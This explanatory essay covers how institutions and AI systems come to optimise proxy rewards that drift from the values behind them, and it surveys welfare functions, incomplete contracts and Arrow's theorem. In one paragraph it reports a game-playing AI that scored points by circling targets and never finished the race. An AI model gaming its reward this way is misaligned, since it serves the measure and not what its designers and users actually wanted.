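# Choosing the reward an institution optimises: aligning incentives with ethical values

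## What does it mean for an institution to optimise a reward?

An institution is an organisation or a system of rules that shapes how people act, such as a firm, school system, hospital, ministry, market or central bank. People set up institutions, or keep them going, for the sake of things they value, such as health, learning, safety or companionship. The rewards that institutions and their staff receive from day to day are usually easier to count, such as profit, test scores, budgets or votes. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have long asked how to choose those rewards so that they serve the values behind them. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken up the question more recently, because they train AI systems on numerical rewards and run into similar failures.

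The economist Douglass North gave the best-known definition of institutions, calling them "the rules of the game" of a society. *The functions of institutions* (Hindriks and Guala, 2019) adds that a rule on paper does little unless people have reason to follow it. It gives the example of two drivers who keep meeting at a crossroads. If the same driver always gives way, the arrangement is unfair to that driver, and if both toss a coin, they will sometimes crash. A traffic light solves the problem. Once each driver expects the other to stop at red and go at green, neither gains by doing anything else. An institution in this sense needs no staff or headquarters, so a market or a system of property law can be one.

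### From a value to a reward

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how the reward a social media platform optimises can end up far from the value it started with. A user opens the app wanting meaningful connection. The recommender system, which picks what each user sees, registers this only as engagement, such as clicks and time spent. The company tracks daily active users, advertisers buy ad impressions, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

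Most of the subject's terms name parts of this chain. An objective is what an institution ought to bring about, stated precisely enough to compare outcomes. "After a year, users have more people to confide in than they would have had without the platform" is an objective, while "connection" is too vague to be one. A measure is a recorded number that people use to judge how far the institution meets its objective. A proxy is a measure that stands in for an objective nobody can observe directly. For example, the company can't directly observe closeness between friends, so it may use daily active users as a proxy. The reward is what the institution or its staff gain, such as revenue for the company or a bonus or promotion for a manager. An incentive is the rule that ties the reward to behaviour or to a measure, such as a bonus for every manager whose product gains 5% more daily users this quarter.

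Information drops out along the way. Someone who came to arrange dinner with a friend and someone who cannot stop scrolling each add one to the count of daily active users. Edelman and colleagues want institutions to carry a fuller record of what people care about, which they call a "thick" model of value. They also warn against taking their chain too literally, since real institutions do not form a strict hierarchy and information does not shrink steadily at every step. For instance, a company can survey its users and learn things its engagement figures left out.

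Schools show another way to lose an objective. Edelman and colleagues observe that political pressure puts the focus on standardised test scores, which narrows the options that parents and voters consider. Policy debate is then about how to raise scores. Many participants might prefer schools that produce creative or well-rounded citizens, but they can't organise around that goal because nobody has put it into words.

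### Optimising without a single mind

To optimise something is to search for the option that yields the most of it. One person can do this deliberately, but a company with thousands of staff cannot do it in quite the same way, because nobody there knows all the options and few employees care about quarterly revenue for its own sake. Nevertheless, several ordinary mechanisms make the company behave roughly as though it were searching.

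Pay and dismissal are the most familiar ways an institution's reward reaches the people who work in it. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave a classic account of them in 1972, which the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) explains. When people work as a team, each can slack a little at the others' expense, so the team accepts a monitor, who keeps whatever money remains after everyone else is paid. This gives the monitor a reason to find shirkers and dismiss them. It also gives the monitor a reason to pay the others in line with what they contribute, since arbitrary pay would lower output and therefore the monitor's own share. The monitor's reward thus affects workers who never see the profit. In a ministry or a university, budgets and promotions can have a similar effect, because departments with good figures get more posts and other departments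 copy them.

Competition can produce the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose a hundred platforms try different designs, and investors abandon those that lose money. After some years the surviving designs will be good at raising revenue, whatever their designers had in mind. Hindriks and Guala borrow a distinction from the philosophy of biology between two kinds of function. An institution's etiological function is the benefit that explains why it persists, as pumping blood explains why hearts persist. Money, for example, persists because it spares a butcher who wants vegetables from having to find a grocer who wants meat. An institution's teleological function is the set of values it ought to secure. Revenue largely explains why the platform survives, while connection is one of the values it ought to secure, and nothing in the selection process ensures that the two agree. Hindriks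 and Guala limit their claim to why institutions persist, and they know of no satisfactory general account of how institutions arise.

All these mechanisms work on people who have aims of their own. Institutions can change the consequences of acting on those aims, and some also try to change the aims themselves. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) says institutions do only the first. A property right, for example, makes theft a worse option than trade without making anyone less greedy. But *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that parents, managers and military leaders try to change what people want, and that much of religion and morality has the same purpose.

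Institutions therefore optimise only in a loose sense. An institution moves towards more reward from wherever it stands, with delays and mistakes, and may never get near the maximum. Korinek and Balwit offer a practical test for when to use such language. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, because we can predict its behaviour more efficiently from the goal than from a description of its parts. A robot is an agent by this test while it is running, but not once it is scrap metal. Likewise, a business can be described as pursuing profit, and a university as pursuing research and teaching.

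### Reward functions and incomplete contracts

In machine learning the word "reward" has an exact meaning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning. A person, or a program called a reward function, scores what the AI system does. Training then searches among possible policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, for the one with the highest expected total of

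r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The analogy with a firm is easy to draw. Business practices take the place of policies, revenue takes the place of r, and hiring, firing, imitation and bankruptcy do the searching.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) develop the comparison most fully, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start from a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system with the game's points. The system scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. The designers' reward matched their wishes only in the situations they had thought of. The two authors observe that economists have studied the same problem for decades under the name of incomplete contracts.

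A complete contract would fix the agent's payment for every action in every state of the world, and would align the agent's interests perfectly with those of the principal, the person who hires the agent. Nobody can write one, because the parties fail to foresee some circumstances, decide that others are too unlikely to be worth drafting for, and care about things a court could never verify, such as effort or honesty. Even a contract that looks complete usually has gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 has no clause about rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for nearly every cause of incompleteness, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

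They explain why human contracts work as well as they do with the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The room was empty in training. Later someone puts a vase of water in the robot's path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker with the equivalent contract, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around it, because law and custom add an unwritten term to her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel ashamed.

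A written rule against breaking vases would not give the robot the same ability. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, the worker should perhaps let the vase fall, but perhaps not if the patients hold it sacred. Human workers judge such cases by predicting what their community would condemn, and they can consult a lawyer or a court when unsure. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, fills in vague instructions with rules about what authority they reasonably imply, and penalises agents who misbehave.

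The argument applies to institutions as much as to robots. A bonus for daily active users is also an incomplete contract, since it does not forbid, say, making the app hard to leave. Only law, professional norms and conscience restrain a manager chasing the bonus. A crude reward therefore seems likely to do less harm where those restraints are strong, and more where a business is so new that neither law nor custom covers it yet.

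The comparison also has limits on the AI side. Human agents have their own interests, while a designer chooses an AI system's reward, so designer and system should in principle share a goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict appears as soon as the specified reward differs from what people value. A reward function can at least be inspected, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the feature that sets AI apart from the older economics of incentives. But people who can read the reward function may still not understand the system trained on it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that AI agents are optimisers and yet "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Outsiders often cannot be sure what a large company is optimising either, since its published targets may differ from what wins promotion there.

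### Serving the operator and serving society

A standard remedy in economics for some incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent. An owner keeps all the profit and so has reason to care about everything that affects it, including things no contract could list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to Facebook's news feed. An algorithm that maximises clicks may damage users' long-term attachment to the site. "Selling" Facebook to the algorithm would mean giving it all the concerns that users and advertisers have, and that Facebook has because of them.

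That would repair the link between the algorithm and the company, but it would do less for people whose losses never show up in the company's accounts. Korinek and Balwit say an AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction that its parties do not pay for.

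Their main example is a developer called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model increases political polarisation. In one version, the polarisation dismays Mark, who had specified his goal too narrowly. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, he learns of it and carries on. The model is then doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. An engineer could fix the first failure by improving the model, but fixing the second requires a law, a social norm or some other outside pressure on Mark.

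Institutions can be misaligned in the same two ways. A sales team may follow its bonus scheme exactly and still harm the firm, or it may serve the firm perfectly while the firm pollutes a river. Korinek and Balwit add that a system can be aligned with one group and at odds with a larger one, as when a company's AI benefits its own workers, shareholders and suppliers by taking market share from a rival. In their account, social alignment requires only that the balance of benefits and harms be the one society would choose, so some externalities are acceptable. An AI system that displaces some jobs, for example, may create enough value to be worth having.

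### Do markets and institutions have objectives?

All of this assumes there is an objective to get right. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, applied this assumption to whole markets. He suggested that some bad market outcomes amount to missing components in the objective function that markets are "systematically optimizing for". He wanted to work out whether and how to add the missing incentives, and did not conclude that anyone should dismantle markets. He expected taxes, subsidies and regulation to go wrong too, partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to track its goal less well once it becomes a target.

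Critics answer that a market has no objective function for a designer to amend, because it consists of people who trade for their own reasons. On this view, bad outcomes arise when people pursuing their own interests cannot reach a result that would suit them all. Friedrich Hayek laid the groundwork for this objection in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964, reprinted by the Online Library of Liberty). He argued that social order consists of adaptation to more circumstances than any one person can know, and that the more complex the order people aim for, the more their control is limited to its abstract features.

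Economic theory gives Eckersley some support. The first welfare theorem states that voluntary trade in a perfect market leads to an outcome in which no one can gain without someone else losing. Such an outcome, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, also maximises a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole society from how each person fares. In its simplest form it is

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

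where each u is one person's well-being by that person's own lights and each w is a weight. The weights depend on what people own at the start, so someone with little to trade counts for little. The conditions are severe. Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, list complete markets, perfect competition, perfect information and the absence of externalities among them, and no real economy meets them all.

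The critics are right about the mechanism, since W describes where trade ends up and no trader consults it. But their point is a weaker objection to reform than it may appear, because legislators can change who owns what, or tax a polluting product, and trade will then settle somewhere else, much as if someone had altered W. So "objective" is a modelling term for a market, but it can be more literal inside an organisation, where a board can rewrite the bonus plan or a ministry can change its funding formula. Even there, the term calls for some caution, because one long-standing view in economics treats the firm itself as a legal fiction, a web of contracts that brings the conflicting aims of many people into balance.

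Another objection accepts that institutions have goals but holds that they handle them rather well. In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (2025), Raymond Douglas remarked that people are "less than perfect" at keeping institutions open to correction. A commenter replied that the US Federal Reserve, given a goal such as maximum employment and stable prices, will basically follow it within legal and ethical bounds. If an AI system with the same powers behaved as well, the commenter argued, people would say that someone had solved the alignment problem. The commenter added that institutions are harder to work on than AI in some ways, since no one can copy the Federal Reserve to test it, and there is no equivalent of gradient descent, the procedure that improves an AI model through many small adjustments to its parameters. Douglas answered that he had only meant to point out the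 parallels and had not ranked the two problems by difficulty.

The commenter compares a real central bank with an imagined AI, so the claim is a judgement rather than a measured result. It does fit Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument, because central bankers work among statutes, hearings, professional standards and a watchful press, which supply the terms that a two-part goal leaves out. If so, the Federal Reserve's good behaviour is at least as much evidence that these surroundings work as that the goal does, and the same goal might work out badly in an institution without them.

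### Choosing, rewarding and checking

Discussions of incentives often conflate three problems: choosing an objective, pursuing it, and reviewing how it was pursued. The three are easy to distinguish at the Federal Reserve. According to its *What is the basic legal framework that determines the conduct of monetary policy?* (2025), Congress wrote the bank's objectives into law, left it a good deal of independence in pursuing them, and required it to account for its conduct to Congress and the public.

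On the social media platform, the same few people may choose the objective, reward it and check the result, so it takes some effort to separate these problems. Choosing the objective means deciding what counts as connection, and whether the interests of people who never use the platform count too. This is largely an ethical question, which engagement data cannot settle. Rewarding the objective means deciding which numbers, if any, should affect pay, budgets and survival, given that staff will respond to them. Checking the result requires an evaluation, which compares what happened under the platform's rules with what would have happened without them. A rise in daily active users is not enough to make that comparison, because the number could rise whether people had found friends or had stopped seeing them anywhere else.

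## What should institutions be trying to achieve?

Suppose a ministry has to choose between three policies that affect three people, and it knows exactly how well each person's life would go under each policy. A score of 0 means a life with nothing good in it, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
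| A | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 105 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 80 | 4 |

The ministry has all the measurements it needs, but it can't say which policy is best until it decides how to combine the scores. Policy A has the largest sum, B the largest product and C the highest minimum. Each of these calculations is a social welfare function, and each has had serious defenders.

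### Willingness to pay

Governments often measure benefits in money rather than well-being scores. Cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use to assess regulations, adds up what people would pay for a policy's benefits and compares the total with the cost.

The theory behind it dates from the 1930s, when the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Economists who agreed could say little about any policy that left some people worse off. An encyclopedia article, *Welfare Economics*, describes how economists debated the problem using the Corn Laws, British restrictions on grain imports that Parliament repealed in 1846. Roy Harrod held that the community's gain from repeal exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone counted as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists could avoid that assumption by asking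 whether the winners gained enough to compensate the landlords in full and still be better off.

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the older approach to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist can combine the readings only by choosing weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer equal weights to any others. The compensation test seemed to avoid the choice. In practice analysts apply it by adding up

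p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where p is the most a person would pay to have the change or, with a minus sign, the least that person would accept to put up with it. If the total is above zero, the change passes.

In the 1970s, the American judge Richard Posner based a theory of law, called wealth maximisation, on this total. Its supporters like that people supply the values themselves. Someone who pays $50 for a thing shows that it is worth at least $50 to them, and no official has to decide whether they are right to want it. Posner also argued that people in effect consent to wealth-maximising rules because they can expect to gain from them on the whole, much as the buyer of a lottery ticket consents to the risk of losing.

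The main dispute about the method is over who benefits, but it also has some flaws as accounting. Choi notes in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* that two situations can each pass the compensation test when compared with the other. Choi also distinguishes the test from wealth maximisation, which only approximates it because a policy may change the prices used to value things.

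Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), imagines a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park, and residents of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, although a park would add the same amount of well-being in either place. By the willingness-to-pay test, the city should build only in the rich neighbourhood.

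This happens because what people would pay for a benefit is roughly the well-being it brings them divided by the well-being a dollar brings them. A dollar does less for a rich person, so a rich person would pay more for the same benefit. In effect, the city is weighting people again, counting each unit of the rich neighbourhood's well-being four times as much. In a real case Liscow describes in *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the US Department of Transportation valued an hour saved by building an airport at $63 and an hour saved on a bus line at $25.

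Efficient policies don't always favour the rich. If a factory's smoke costs a laundromat a dollar of profit, the owner would pay a dollar to stop it, whether rich or poor. Where efficiency does favour the rich, analysts can correct for it with equity weights, which count a poor person's dollar for more. Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022) cites estimates that a dollar is worth thirteen times as much to a poor person as to a rich one.

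Defenders of the unweighted total answer that there are better ways to help the poor. Residents who value a park at $500,000 would rather have the $1 million it costs. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, generalise this argument. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and a court adopts an inefficient rule that takes a further 1% of their income and passes it to the poor. High earners now lose 31 cents of each extra dollar, so the rule discourages work as much as a 31% tax would. The tax would raise the same money for the poor without the rule's waste.

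In their longer example, an efficient rule for accidents costs everyone $1,000 a year in precautions and harm. Under an alternative rule, damages rise with the injurer's income, which leaves the poorest people $500 better off and the richest $1,000 worse off. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, the alternative wastes $250 per person, because rich people take too much care and poor people too little. A government that kept the efficient rule and adjusted the income tax could leave everyone as well off as under the alternative and have $250 per person left over.

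The argument works only if somebody adjusts the tax. Liscow assumes that a policy's effects tend to "stick", since legislators rarely raise benefits to make up for where a city put its park, but concedes that how often this happens is an open question. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that courts could do much better, because legislators would notice any large redistribution through the courts. Choi argues that a park for the rich is hardly biased if the rich pay for it. That seems right if local fees fund the park, but not if the money comes from taxes that both neighbourhoods share.

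Hicks took compensation more seriously than the test's later reputation suggests. He wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", and wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure to compensate the losers. A finance ministry can do this because it controls taxes as well as spending, but a parks department that maximises willingness to pay must rely on another institution to compensate the people it leaves worse off.

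### The sum of well-being

The oldest of the formulas based on well-being is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

with the same weight for everyone. The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson proposed it in the eighteenth century, as what an impartial spectator would want, and Jeremy Bentham made it famous. Their view, utilitarianism, has modern supporters in Layard and De Neve, who in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* recommend well-being as the test of public policy. They have in mind how people feel about their lives, which surveys can ask about directly.

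Layard and De Neve extend the sum to future years, multiplying well-being t years from now by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is a small discount for uncertainty. They use the British government's figure of 1.5% a year, so a year of good life 50 years from now counts for about 47% of one today. Economists who discount future income at 3.5%, partly because they expect later generations to be richer, count a pound received then as about 17 pence today.

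Utilitarians regard the sum as the plainest way to treat people as equals, because a unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it. The economist John Harsanyi gave another argument for the sum, in which someone chooses a policy from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the three people they will turn out to be. If they have an equal chance of being each person, their expected well-being is 5.67 under A, 5 under B and 4.33 under C. Harsanyi concluded that a rational chooser would take A.

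Total well-being doesn't favour the rich in the way that willingness to pay does. If an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, moving it from rich to poor raises the total, before counting any loss from people working less. But the total doesn't depend on how well-being is spread. Layard and De Neve point out that two people at 8 and 2 count for as much as two people at 5.

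John Rawls objected that this overlooks the separateness of persons. Someone who endures an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache chooses sensibly, because the same person bears the pain and gets the relief. But if the ministry moves from B to A, the first person gains 3 and the second gains 1, while the third loses 2. Nobody experiences the net gain of 2, and it does not compensate the third person for their loss.

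A utilitarian can reply that every budget involves such trades. A hospital that pays for one patient's operation has less to spend on another's, and if no gain to one person could justify a loss to someone else, each person could veto almost any policy. This shows that an institution has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, but not that it should weigh them equally however badly off the losers are.

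### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians want a different rate. Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, describes their complaint against utilitarianism as its having "no special solicitude for the wretched of the Earth". Their formula is

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where g is a function that always rises with well-being, but rises more slowly the higher well-being already is. A square root has this shape. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the square root, and going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16.

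Adler and Norheim explain the view in *Prioritarianism in Practice* with an example that Thomas Nagel devised and Derek Parfit put into numbers. A parent with one healthy child and one with a serious health condition is choosing between living in the city and living in a suburb. In the city, where treatment is available, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 and the other's 10. In the suburb, the figures would be 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, but many people feel inclined to choose the city.

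One reason to choose the city is that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Parfit thought this was a better reason than the claim that inequality is bad in itself. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody stood below them. A prioritarian therefore has no reason to make the healthy child as badly off as the other, whereas a person who cared only about equality would have one.

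How much extra weight to give the worse off is a further choice. The square roots of the ministry's scores add up to 6.612 under A, 6.614 under B and 6.236 under C, so B narrowly wins. With slightly milder weights, A would stay ahead. With much heavier ones, such as adding up −1/u², C comes out best. The choice of weights also changes the answer in Parfit's example, where the square root favours the suburb and −1/u narrowly favours the city.

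Adler and Norheim count this flexibility as an advantage. Like the simple sum, the formula also lets an analyst ignore anyone whom a policy doesn't affect. Layard and De Neve accept that science can't settle the weights, and advise governments to calculate the simple sum and then check whether different weights change the answer. In the ministry's case the answer changes easily, so the officials would have to defend their weights in public. In many other cases the same policy will come out best under every plausible set of weights.

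Risk causes the view more trouble. According to Voorhoeve's summary of an earlier book by Adler, large-scale policies should maximise the expected value of a prioritarian function. Suppose the ministry can give all three people 4.5 for certain, or toss a single coin that puts them all at 9 or all at 1. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so all three will want it if the scores already reflect how they feel about risk. But the expected square root is 2 for the gamble and about 2.12 for the certain option. A prioritarian ministry would therefore choose the certain option, overruling all three people for their own good even though there is no conflict between them to settle.

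One reply is to apply g to each person's expected well-being, which respects their wishes here. However, that version would also accept a lottery certain to leave someone at 1, provided everyone had a fair chance. Prioritarians who apply g to final outcomes say that a person who ends up at 1 is badly off however willingly they gambled. Their argument is reasonable for a government that must look after the losers, but it is harder to accept when the losers chose the risk themselves.

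### The product of well-being levels

The mathematician John Nash arrived at another formula in 1950 by asking how two rational people would settle a bargain. Extended to n people, it is

W = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where d is what each person would have if they failed to agree. The products in the ministry's table take every d to be zero. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the rule with zero fallbacks is also a prioritarian one, with g as the logarithm. A policy improves the product if, multiplied together, the proportional gains outweigh the proportional losses.

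Nash supported maximising the product of people's gains in well-being by proving that no other rule meets four conditions. The agreement should leave no way to help one person without hurting another. It should treat people in identical positions identically. It should stay the same if an option nobody would have chosen is removed, or if anyone's well-being is recorded in different units.

The condition about units partly answers Robbins's worry. If the third person's scores were on a scale ten times as fine, 1, 3 and 4 would become 10, 30 and 40. The sums would be 26, 42 and 49, and the best policy by the sum would switch from A to C for no good reason. The products would be 600, 1,050 and 800, so B would still be the best policy by the product.

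But the product depends on what each person could get without an agreement. If the first person could get 6, C would leave them worse off than no agreement and would be ruled out. The gains under A would be 4, 6 and 1, with a product of 24, and under B 1, 5 and 3, with a product of 15. The ministry would choose A, and the third person would do worse because the first had a better fallback. That is a reasonable prediction of how bargaining goes, but a poor guide to what a public institution should aim for. A defender of the formula can set the fallbacks at some fair minimum instead, but deciding what is fair takes the same ethical judgement that the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

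### The position of the worst off

Rawls also used the veil of ignorance, but drew a different conclusion from it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their class, talents or beliefs. Unlike Harsanyi, he gave them no odds of becoming one person or another. They must also live with the result, and some positions in society may be intolerable. Rawls argued that they would play safe and make the worst position as good as possible. In terms of well-being, that is

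W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

which selects C, where the lowest score is 4. Supporters can say that this is the easiest choice to justify to the person who does worst under it, because every alternative would have left someone even worse off.

The bare formula gives no credit for helping anyone but the worst off, so policies scoring (4, 4, 4) and (9, 9, 4) tie. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst positions and, if necessary, the third-worst. A harder problem is that a tiny gain at the bottom outweighs any loss elsewhere. The ministry would have to prefer C to a policy scoring (10, 10, 3.9). Harsanyi thought it absurd to act as though the worst outcome were certain to happen to you. Someone who is merely cautious behind the veil would choose something closer to the prioritarian rule.

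Rawls's theory is less exposed to such cases than the formula. He applied it to a society's basic institutions, not to each decision a ministry makes, and only after equal liberties and fair opportunity were secure. He also compared people by what he called primary goods, such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect, rather than by well-being.

One reason to prefer primary goods is the problem of expensive tastes. Suppose the third person is at 1 because he has cultivated a love of fine wine and can't enjoy anything cheaper. A ministry that maximises the lowest well-being score would have to buy him the wine, perhaps with money from people content with beer. Prioritarians face a milder version of the same demand. Rawls answered that adults are responsible for their tastes and can claim only a fair share of resources to pursue them.

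That reply works well for wine but badly for disability. A person who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than others to get to work, and so be able to do much less with the same income. Amartya Sen took this as a reason to look beyond both resources and satisfaction.

### What people are able to do and be

Sen's second reason for distrusting satisfaction was that people adapt to hardship. A woman whose family kept her out of school may have learned to want little and report that she is content. A ministry guided by her satisfaction score would conclude that she needs little help.

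Layard and De Neve reply that people also adapt to good fortune. If a government takes from the privileged and gives to the deprived, the deprived gain less than one might expect, but the privileged also lose less, so the case for redistribution is largely unchanged. They add that people adapt poorly to some hardships, including chronic pain, mental pain, imprisonment and intolerable noise, and that policy should give these priority. The argument is persuasive about income transfers but less so about the woman who missed school, because other people's scores don't help us judge whether her own score reflects what she lost.

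Sen's alternative was to ask about capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. For each person there is a set

Qᵢ = {b₁, b₂, b₃, …}

in which each b is a whole way of living that is open to them, including how healthy and educated they would be and whether they could take part in public life. A better set is one that contains more of what people have reason to value. Sen also cared about agency, people's power to pursue aims of their own, which may include aims that do nothing for their well-being.

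This definition doesn't yet say how to rank policies. Martha Nussbaum proposed a minimum for every person:

cᵢₖ ≥ tₖ for each person i and each capability k

where c is how much of a capability someone has, and t is the threshold below which a life lacks dignity. Her list has ten entries, among them bodily health, the use of the senses and imagination, friendship, play, and control over one's surroundings. Under this rule an institution can't make up for one person's lack of schooling with another's good health, or even with better health for the same person.

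Critics ask who gets to write the list. A philosopher may present the values of one class or culture as everyone's, and an official who thinks a contented person lacks something important may be mistaken. Nussbaum answered that her entries are general and open to revision, and that each country should work out the details. They also protect people's ability to do something without requiring them to do it, so a religious person with enough food may still fast. Sen refused to fix one list for all purposes and left the choice to public debate.

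Those answers reduce the danger of imposing values on people, but a ministry that can't bring everyone above every threshold must weigh health against schooling, and the list doesn't set their relative importance. The ministry can still identify a policy that improves some capabilities and worsens none. To choose between other policies, it needs weights, which Sen declined to supply, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings suggests that debate may not produce a consistent set. Capabilities therefore seem more useful for deciding what belongs in an objective than for settling close budget decisions.

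### Rights as limits on what may be maximised

All these rules judge an institution by outcomes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people have rights which limit what others may do to them, whatever the benefits. A limit of this kind changes the form of the problem, which becomes

maximise W(x), choosing x only from R

where R contains the options that violate nobody's rights. Suppose policy A required the ministry to seize the third person's home. A would drop out, and a ministry that maximised the sum would choose B. Rights in this sense aren't simply a heavily weighted part of W. Nozick held that an official may not violate one person's rights even to prevent two similar violations by somebody else.

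In a standard example, a runaway train will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him would mean one death instead of five, but most people still think it would be wrong. Layard and De Neve reply that a society which allowed such acts would make millions of people feel unsafe, so achieving the greatest happiness requires firm rules and legal rights. On their view, legislators create rights to promote welfare rather than discovering rights that already exist.

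This gives a utilitarian government good reason to protect most of the rights that Nozick wanted. Unlike Nozick's, its reason depends on people feeling unsafe when rights are violated, so it would not apply to a killing that stayed secret, even though the killing would still be objectionable. However, a right that can never be overridden can lead to terrible results, and Nozick left open whether rights hold when the alternative is a catastrophe.

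An institution can accept limits on how it acts and still need a social welfare function. Adler and Norheim suggest that people who believe in such limits can use the prioritarian formula for the part of ethics that concerns outcomes. For example, a hospital might operate only on patients who consent, and give priority to the sickest of them.

Nozick's own list of rights left little room for that kind of compromise, because it included strong property rights. If a million basketball fans each freely pay a star player 25 cents, the player ends up $250,000 richer, and Nozick saw no injustice for a government to correct. He compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. His view would therefore rule out the income tax that Kaplow and Shavell rely on, and most policies that aim at a particular pattern of well-being.

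Critics such as the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel answer that property rights are products of law. The player's $250,000 depends on contract law, on courts and police, and on the taxes that pay for them, so he never owned a pre-tax fortune independently of the state. If they are right, a government must already have an objective in mind when it decides what people own. Choi discusses the same argument because some lawyers use it against efficiency. The argument is much weaker for the man on the bridge, whose claim not to be killed doesn't seem to depend on any law.

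## Can many people's values be combined into one objective?

The ministry in the last example had scores for all three people on a single scale. Real institutions seldom know that much. They can more easily find out which options people prefer, by asking or holding a vote, but voting can fail even with three people and three options. Suppose a town council has money for one new building, and its members rank the options like this.

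| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Beth | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Carlos | Park | Clinic | Library |

Amir and Carlos prefer the clinic to the library, Amir and Beth prefer the library to the park, and Beth and Carlos prefer the park to the clinic. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the council builds, two of its three members would have preferred another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

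A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair has the council vote between the clinic and the library first, and then between the winner and the park, the council builds the park. If the first vote is between the library and the park, and the winner then faces the clinic, the council builds the clinic.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. Instead of testing voting methods one at a time, he listed conditions that a good method should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

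- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the method ranks it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

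Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting, for instance, meets all of them except social ordering.

One way to avoid the problem is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose the council is deciding how much to spend on a clinic, and each member has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle. The winner is the median voter's favourite amount, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. Discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern, but it is less likely to help when the options differ in several ways, as a clinic, a library and a park do.

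Another option is to give up independence. In a Borda count with four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on. Suppose the council adds a museum to the list, and Beth and Carlos now both put the library first and the clinic second, while Amir puts the clinic first and the library second. The library wins by 11 points to 10. But if Amir pretends to rank the library last, it drops to 9 and the clinic wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly responded to this criticism by saying that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

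Weakening the social ordering condition achieves less. A council could let the clinic tie with the library and the library tie with the park, and still rank the clinic above the park. Allan Gibbard proved that the only extra methods this allows are ones that give each member of some group a veto.

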